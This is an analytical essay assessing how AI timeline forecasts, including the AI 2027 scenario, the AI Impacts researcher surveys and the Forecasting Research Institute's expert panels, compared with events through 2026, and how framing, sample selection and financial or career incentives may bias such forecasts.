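In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the pace of real events with their scenario, AI 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace multiplier, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted two or three, and the team put the pace of valuations at 44%.

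| Quantity | In AI 2027 | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times as fast |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, though perhaps not for the largest training run |
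| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising to 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Well behind |

Progress in time horizons was slightly faster than the model's central forecast, but only 0.66 times as fast as the authors' mistaken graph predicted.

Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power. To keep these from dominating, the team averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the kind of average, and summarised the result as roughly 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team chose the method that made its scenario look worse, and its reason is sensible, since it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. But because the result can range from 58% to 84% depending on how the same data are averaged,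 it is a weak basis for dating anything to within a year.

The team used the 0.65 figure to date the takeoff. In AI 2027, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that the later part of the story will run late by the same proportion as the earlier part. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is really two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. The objection is fair, because grading the predictions for 2025 tests only the first story.

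Kokotajlo and Lifland judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, such as the passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, which they admit was already true in April 2025. They were wrong about the race between American companies. The leader was 3 to 9 months ahead in the story, but they estimated that the real lead was at most about two months.

By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's. Revenue had passed the scenario's figures, and valuations had roughly caught up with them.

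### What outsiders found

Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure hid the most important result. AI 2027's takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the team had scored that measure at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mostly because they now thought AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed at the time. This lowered all their estimates of the speedup, but it was still growing about as fast as predicted. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that when they published, they had misjudged the current value of the quantity that mattered most. Lifland called the figure an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly.

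*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), run by an AI consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 predictions. It counts 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. The share confirmed, ahead or on track is therefore 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. Most of the predictions about capabilities were running late, while several about security had come true early. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a fictional model does so in the scenario. The tracker's author checks his verdicts against the AI Futures Project's own grading where he can, so the tracker is not fully independent.

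*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier review, found a similar small delay. An AI agent first beat the scenario's August 2025 projection for OSWorld, a test of computer use, on 3 October.

The harshest assessment is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), which used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for badly specified tasks. A chart published with AI 2027 had projected that models would handle tasks of several months by then, so he concluded that the scenario overestimated real task lengths more than 100-fold.

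The chart used METR's test tasks, which are tidier than real work, and Naam acknowledges that the authors expected a gap between the two. His comparison therefore doesn't show that their forecast of METR's measure was wrong. But the story depends on AI that can do actual research inside a company, and his data are more relevant to that than the benchmark is.

Other scenarios have had less scrutiny. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions and finds three on track, four that nobody can settle yet, and one clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fade.

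### Other forecasts for the same year

AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but forecasters who answered narrower questions about that year mostly underestimated progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the predictions of 421 people who had taken an online survey around the start of the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If such early dates come from a general tendency to expect too much of AI, these respondents should have overestimated progress in 2025 as well.

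| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

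The median forecast was too low on five of the seven questions, though only slightly on two of them. The largest error was on revenue, and anchoring may explain part of it. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But someone who tripled the correct figure would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

People who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well on one-year questions as those who expected them later, so a good record on these questions gives little guidance about whose long-range dates to trust. Two people who agree about next year's test scores can still differ by decades on when such machines will arrive, because they disagree about how much those scores matter.

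Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey, so Lifland's team helped produce this evidence too. Ajeya Cotra of METR found the same tendency in her own forecasts for 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored ten tasks, five that she had given about an 80% chance of being done by AI that year and five that she had given about 20%. Those odds implied about five successes by December. By mid-August AI had clearly managed two, beating a Pokémon game and getting full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed two more. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, although some colleagues had told her in January that she was too bullish. Ten tasks, several with debatable outcomes, are too few to establish a rate that precisely.

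Public statements erred in the opposite direction. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects public predictions about 2025 and gives verdicts on twelve of them, nine of which expected too much of AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor judged false in the sense that matters. One of Taylor's own predictions was also wrong, because she had underestimated language models.

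Only one of the twelve predictions was fully correct. Gary Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of test tasks named after him and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus, a sceptic, made this forecast confidently, but forecasts that something difficult won't happen within a few months are usually correct. The annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), which lists 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses from 2018 to 2024, notes that predicting nothing unusual would have scored well but told readers nothing.

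Taylor warns that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. This selection effect probably explains much of the difference between her collection and the survey. AI Impacts found a similar pattern, with earlier dates in public statements than in surveys. The effect also makes scenarios such as AI 2027 harder to judge, because they too are public statements that their authors chose to make.

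### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The team has also changed its forecast dates several times, for milestones that don't match exactly. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that the company would choose to keep over its whole human research staff, even if those people were the best in the world.

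| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | 2027 |

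The dates moved later over 2025, and the team's new December 2025 model reflected this. Other forecasters were also reassessing. Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that AI might by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

The dates then moved earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than the 5.5 months they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The faster doubling rate comes from measurements that anyone can check, but the lower requirement is a judgement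 that availability bias may have influenced.

In August the team said its dates were slightly earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Both gave similar dates to the time-horizon method, which made the authors somewhat more confident. Lifland's 80% range was still wide, from June 2027 to October 2070.

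Less than three months later, a METR report on the pace of research at Anthropic led to a much larger change in the team's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

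A closely related measure had been 17% in February, so either AI's contribution to research grew enormously within nine months or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

### Were the revisions predictable?

A forecaster who expects to change their mind in a particular direction should change it now. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and is waiting for a report that is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. If an encouraging report would raise the estimate to 55%, a discouraging one should lower it to 25%, because the average of the two has to equal today's 40%:

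probability today = average of the possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is

A forecaster who would say 55% whatever they read in a report should already say 55% before reading it. If a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction, and a reader could have predicted this from their past revisions, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to evidence or biased in one direction.

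This rule applies to probabilities, and changes in expected dates can mislead. Suppose a forecaster always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, which implies an expected wait of ten years. Nine times out of ten, the year passes without AGI and the expected date moves one year later. One time in ten, AGI arrives nine years earlier than expected, so the changes balance out on average. A critic who saw only the years of delay would wrongly accuse this forecaster of bias. However, the team's forecast moved more in 2025 than the passage of time alone would explain, and much of the change came from fixes to the model.

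If we include Kokotajlo's shift from 2027 to 2028 while AI 2027 was being written, his forecast has moved later twice and then earlier three times, returning to roughly the year it started from. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, half of all series of five revisions would contain a run of at least three in the same direction. The series is therefore almost no evidence of a persistent bias in either direction. It doesn't rule one out either, especially since the milestones changed and the three revisions of 2026 drew on overlapping evidence.

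In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argued that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report had made a mistake earlier, because staff at the AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. The April update offers some support for this, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors noted that researchers at AI companies expected automated research sooner than they themselves did, but gave the claims little weight.

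But company staff have an interest in saying so, and Amodei's claim about code shows the risk of taking their word for it. A large revision can also be the correct response to surprising news. Events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, but even one still counts against the August model. If a rival model that seemed equally plausible beforehand had given the same acceleration a 30% chance, the rival's probability should rise from 50% to about 88%.

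### Objections to the November forecast

That argument assumes the team's figure of 1.7 is right. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.24. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

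On 22 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew much of his earlier support for the findings. He argued that Anthropic had probably also increased its computing power for experiments, since any company whose researchers become more productive would want to. He cited a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the growth rate of that computing power speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. If such effects multiply, this would still leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain. His objection weakens the case for AI as the cause. But for experimental computing power to matter as much as AI, as he expects, its growth rate would have to have more than doubled.

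He also doubted the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculated that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the company's best models, which he converted into a speed-up of about 1.3. The survey understates AI's total effect because OpenAI asked researchers to compare its best models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI.

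Tadepalli's other main objection is that an AI could outperform every AI researcher and still lack the data to match top experts in fields such as law or medicine. The 35 to 65% forecast for AI that beats experts at nearly everything depends on whether this is true, but the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 does not.

He also called people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". In 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates later, which is evidence against a serious version of this charge, that forecasters move their dates earlier on good news for AI and ignore bad news. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the November revision and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

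The November forecast will be easier to score than most because its main date is only a year away. But it applies only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development, and its authors are calling for such a slowdown, which would make the forecast impossible to test.

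## What surveys and panels of AI experts reveal

Kokotajlo and his co-authors are a handful of people who read one another's drafts. A survey can include thousands of researchers, most of whom have never met. It can also expose some biases before AGI arrives. If organisers randomly assign researchers to two wordings of the same question and the two groups give dates decades apart, at least one wording has produced a biased answer.

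### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 round it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they would be able to do so for every occupation. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

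| Survey | Researchers in the results | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and her co-authors got 2047 by averaging respondents' forecasts, although people often quote it as the median answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not match any respondent's view. If half the respondents were certain that machines would do every task by 2035 and the other half were certain that it would take until 2100, the average would stay at 50% for 65 years.

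The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 18 in 2024. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the expected date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the two, so availability bias may have contributed. Between the same surveys, the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The average shift may have been smaller mostly because respondents expected nearly all of those tasks within about ten years, so the dates could not move much earlier.

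If AI researchers had been unbiased in 2016, we would expect the predicted date to drift slightly later as years passed without such machines. It has moved earlier in every round, which suggests that researchers were too pessimistic about progress in the first surveys. But the date moved by only one year the first time, and researchers may also have overreacted to ChatGPT.

### One future, two dates

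In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task better than people and when they could do every occupation were 69 years apart. The gap has been more than half a century in all four surveys. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researchers.

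Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to a stricter requirement, that companies put the machines to work. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so this can explain the gap only if many of them ignored the instruction.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. In the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they discussed it under the heading "Framing effect", but they changed the heading to "Differences" in the journal version. They still write in the journal version that the gap would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event, but add that respondents may not have thought the two outcomes were so closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.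 Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would become automatable, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become so.

This last step could easily push dates later, because respondents who have just thought about the hardest job to automate have an obstacle fresh in mind. Support theory would predict this effect. AI Impacts could test it by asking a random half of respondents about all occupations without the preliminary questions.

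The researchers also varied how people expressed their forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The 2023 survey would therefore have reported about 2040 if everyone had given years, and about 2057 if everyone had given probabilities. AI Impacts used both forms, so its published date of 2047 lies between the two. The set periods may have acted as anchors, since respondents asked about 50 years could infer that such a long wait is a reasonable possibility.

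In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations and shows the range covered by the middle half of respondents, which makes the disagreement much harder to overlook. Pooling gives a date between those from the two questions, which is an improvement only if the answers to the two questions err in opposite directions. If the question about occupations is misleading, including its answers makes the forecast worse.

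### Who becomes an expert, who gets invited and who replies

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. In principle, their views could differ enough to put the survey's dates decades off for the field as a whole. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) how she looked for such a bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 to attract those with no particular interest. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so people who quit in annoyance could have biased the results only slightly.

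Grace also compared respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines with the whole sample. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the figure. It is less helpful for ruling out bias in the forecast dates, because researchers might ignore the survey for reasons unrelated to fear of AI but correlated with when they expect advanced AI.

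AI Impacts found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply to the survey as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected human-level machines earlier. This makes the survey's dates slightly later than those the field as a whole would give. Women were about 66% as likely to reply as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited.

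AI Impacts invites researchers it finds through their publications, but the leading AI companies have been publishing less at the conferences it uses. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey therefore probably includes too few of those companies' staff. If they expect AGI sooner, as the AI 2027 team found, a survey that reached more of them would have given an earlier date than 2042. It is unclear whether that date would have been more accurate, since company researchers see unreleased models but also have a stake in their success.

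Recruiting people through personal contacts makes a sample even less representative. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom saw a serious risk of human extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), Palisade concedes that it found people through its own network, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are.

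People who expect advanced AI soon may be more likely to choose a career in the field, so even a survey that every AI researcher answered could be biased towards early dates. Organisers could measure this bias by asking science students for their forecasts before they specialise and checking later which of them went into AI. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so people drawn to the field by AGI probably do not dominate the results. However, this also means that most respondents were estimating the date of an event they had seldom considered.

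### Months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers who answer a survey in 15 minutes may disagree only because they haven't heard one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together experts on AI, nuclear war and biological risks, general experts on threats to humanity, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on short-term questions, mostly about world events. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams over several months. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments and accuracy on questions that would resolve soon.

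The groups hardly converged, so ignorance of the other side's arguments can't account for much of the disagreement. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The general experts' median was 4.75%. There were only 59 subject experts across all the fields, so the AI experts' median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. Sarma and colleagues observe similar disagreement inside organisations, where people with the same training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

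Nobody can score those extinction forecasts, but several of the tournament's questions about AI have resolved, and the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had given AI about a 21 to 44% chance of doing as well as it did, and superforecasters about 7 to 20%.

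The experts did better on all four questions, although superforecasters usually have the stronger record. This is weak evidence, because the same improvement in language models decided all four, and the forecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared. It also doesn't show that the experts were more accurate about the risk of extinction. A superforecaster who expected slow progress should now think dangerous AI may arrive sooner, but they may have given extinction a low probability mainly because they think people would keep control of such AI.

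Wording had an even larger effect when the institute asked college graduates about the probability of extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers mean such a tiny probability when they write 5%, because someone who wanted a very small whole number would write 0 or 1. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has shown which format gives better-calibrated answers.

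### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. It invited more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, and it also asks superforecasters and members of the public many of the same questions. Because the panel is fixed, a change in its forecasts reflects changed minds, whereas a change between two AI Impacts surveys could also reflect differences in who replied.

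Experts disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the quarter of experts who expect the most from AI forecast that AI-discovered drugs will make up 50% of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the quarter who expect the least forecast 10%. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

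LEAP's most disputed question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can compose a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. Robots load dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer, independently develops cures for cancer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The organisers asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, leaving about half for the moderate scenario.

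In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed enormous progress. Respondents could not choose stagnation, and such high options could anchor their expectations upward. A LEAP report author replied that the question asked for the "best match", so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that other questions cover a wider range. Some people had told the organisers that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

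That reply explains where a pessimist should put their answer, but it doesn't address anchoring. A pessimist can tick "slow" and still come away thinking that slow progress means more than they had assumed. The effect could be large or negligible, and LEAP can't tell which from a single version of the question, as Bouchard pointed out. LEAP could measure the effect by giving a random half of the panel a slow scenario in which AI stays as it was in 2025. The author said that LEAP was running its own tests of wording and would publish them.

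Bouchard's other objection was that the organisers' announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), treated a share of votes as a probability. It originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of spectacular progress, after which 90% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 70% chance of modest progress, after which nobody would. Her expected share is 27%, close to her probability of spectacular progress. But if she answers with the share she considers most likely, she will write 0%. Another expert might be certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. He would answer 23% even though he sees no chance that most panellists will choose "rapid".

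The author at first defended the use of probabilities. Asking people to predict the panel's later verdict lets the organisers reward good forecasts on a question with no objective answer, and other researchers have used similar methods. After titotal, who had also examined the AI 2027 timeline model, raised the issue, the institute changed the report in December 2025. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters when comparing LEAP with a scenario forecast, because the 23% is not the experts' probability for a future like AI 2027.

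### Agreement without accuracy

LEAP's questions about METR's time horizons are much easier to score. A survey that opened on 20 April 2026 asked participants to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

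The three groups were very different, but their forecasts agreed closely, and all of them expected progress to slow down sharply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months requires a doubling time of about seven months. The AI 2027 team had just found that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and at that pace the time horizon would have reached about six hours by the end of the year. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so many respondents may have answered without knowing about it.

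The groups' longer-range forecasts differed much more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Together, the experts' two answers imply slower progress than the recent trend. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes less than one and a half doublings, yet they allowed at least three more years for it.

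The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The tournament's forecasters also underestimated it, as did those who predicted benchmark scores for 2025. Status quo bias would explain all three results, but so would a reasonable belief that such fast growth can't last. These results don't directly show that experts' dates for AGI are too late, because models can do much better on tests than on real tasks, as Naam's data on AI companies' own work suggest.

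Agreement within a panel is weak evidence of accuracy, because its members may all follow the same news and all wrongly expect growth to slow. Organisers can detect framing effects and anchoring by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, and can detect part of the selection bias by comparing people who reply with those who don't. Neither method can detect a bias that everyone shares under every wording. Organisers can find that only by including questions that resolve within a year or two, and even then, a panel that underestimates next year's benchmark scores may still predict AGI too early.

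## How employers, funders and communities influence forecasts

A panel can share a bias if its members work for the same kind of employer, depend on the same funders or listen to the same colleagues. A forecaster may gain money, a better career or a larger audience from a particular answer, or may absorb that answer from the people around them. A published forecast can also change the events it describes. Researchers have measured some of these effects in fields where the outcomes are known. Incentives are easy to find in AGI forecasting, but nobody can yet measure how far they have shifted the predicted arrival dates.

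### Financial interest

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter arranges the sale. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, so it has a reason to want them to praise its clients. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. It found 214 "buy" recommendations from the companies' first year on the market, 112 by the underwriter's own analysts and 102 by analysts at other banks. The table shows how the shares performed compared with those of companies of similar size.

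| Period | Recommended by the underwriter | Recommended by another bank |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The following 12 months | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Differences in skill don't explain the gap, because 12 of the 14 largest banks did better when recommending other banks' clients than when recommending their own. Underwriters also knew more about their clients than anyone else did, but Michaely and Womack found no sign that this made their recommendations more accurate. The poor returns are hard to reconcile with the defense of the practice in *Conflict or Credibility*, which is that a conflicted analyst could pass on good news that securities law discouraged the company from stating itself.

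The bias is well measured, but its cause is less certain. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't, which gave them a motive to favor clients. But a company may also choose a bank because the bank's analyst already likes the company, and an analyst who has worked on a sale for months may sincerely think the client is special. Michaely and Womack could not separate these explanations with their data, so they polled finance professionals. Of the 26 who replied, 23 blamed the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are more credible because they go against the bankers' own interest, but they are still opinions.

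People can have an incentive to please a company before it pays them. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter*, point out that a bank may also want to please companies it hopes to win as clients. Similarly, an AI forecaster who hopes to be hired by an AI company may want to please it, but would have nothing to report in a disclosure statement.

Sarma and colleagues note that the companies that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about AI timelines. In 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Neither the spending nor the forecasts independently confirm the other, because bold forecasts help to justify the spending and the spending makes the forecasts more believable.

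Companies may also spend because they fear falling behind. Suppose a company sees only a 10% chance of AGI within five years, but expects to lose $1 trillion if a rival builds it first. If investing would prevent that loss, the company could sensibly spend up to $100 billion, even though it thinks AGI will probably not arrive by then. Sarma and colleagues make the general point but don't fully apply it, because they rate capital investment as a highly robust signal on a scale that is supposed to account for a signal's independence.

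Financial ties also affect the evidence that forecasters use. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. This is a reason to suspect o3's score, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used the access to inflate it. Better evidence of a broader bias comes from research, cited by Sarma and colleagues, in which outside evaluators often measured substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

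### Career and attention

Officials who forecast a government's budget don't usually profit from their forecasts, but they work for politicians who would like good news. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, budget balances were worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty about distant years leaves more room for wishful thinking. If so, forecasts of AGI are especially open to it because they are so uncertain.

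Official budget forecasts were most optimistic where officials had the most to gain from optimism. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and an optimistic forecast lets a government appear to comply without cutting spending. In those countries, each percentage point by which output exceeded its trend made the two-year budget forecast more optimistic by about 0.5% of GDP, roughly twice the effect in the whole sample. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* also reports that most euro countries with deficits over the limit forecast every year, until the crisis of 2010, that their deficits would fall below it. Countries did not join the euro at random, so the rule may not fully explain the difference, but the pattern closely fits the suspected incentive.

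The incentive can also favour pessimism. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its target of a balanced budget. The direction of the bias depends on which mistake would embarrass the forecaster more. A professor who predicts AGI by 2028 could look foolish within a few years, while one who predicts 2070 will probably have retired before anyone can tell whether that date was too early.

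Since 2000, Chile has tried to remove the incentive by having expert panels insulated from politics estimate the long-run trends behind its budget. Frankel reports that its official forecasts have not been too optimistic, even in booms. But this is only one country, and the panels may not fully explain the result. Frankel's budget data for Chile go back to 1977 and show no optimistic bias over the whole period, so Chile's forecasters may already have been cautious before the reform.

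Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that AI forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that universities, government, civil society and international bodies share the work of checking influential models. Their own review falls slightly short of this standard, because AI models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. That doesn't show that the text favours those companies, especially as the human authors checked it.

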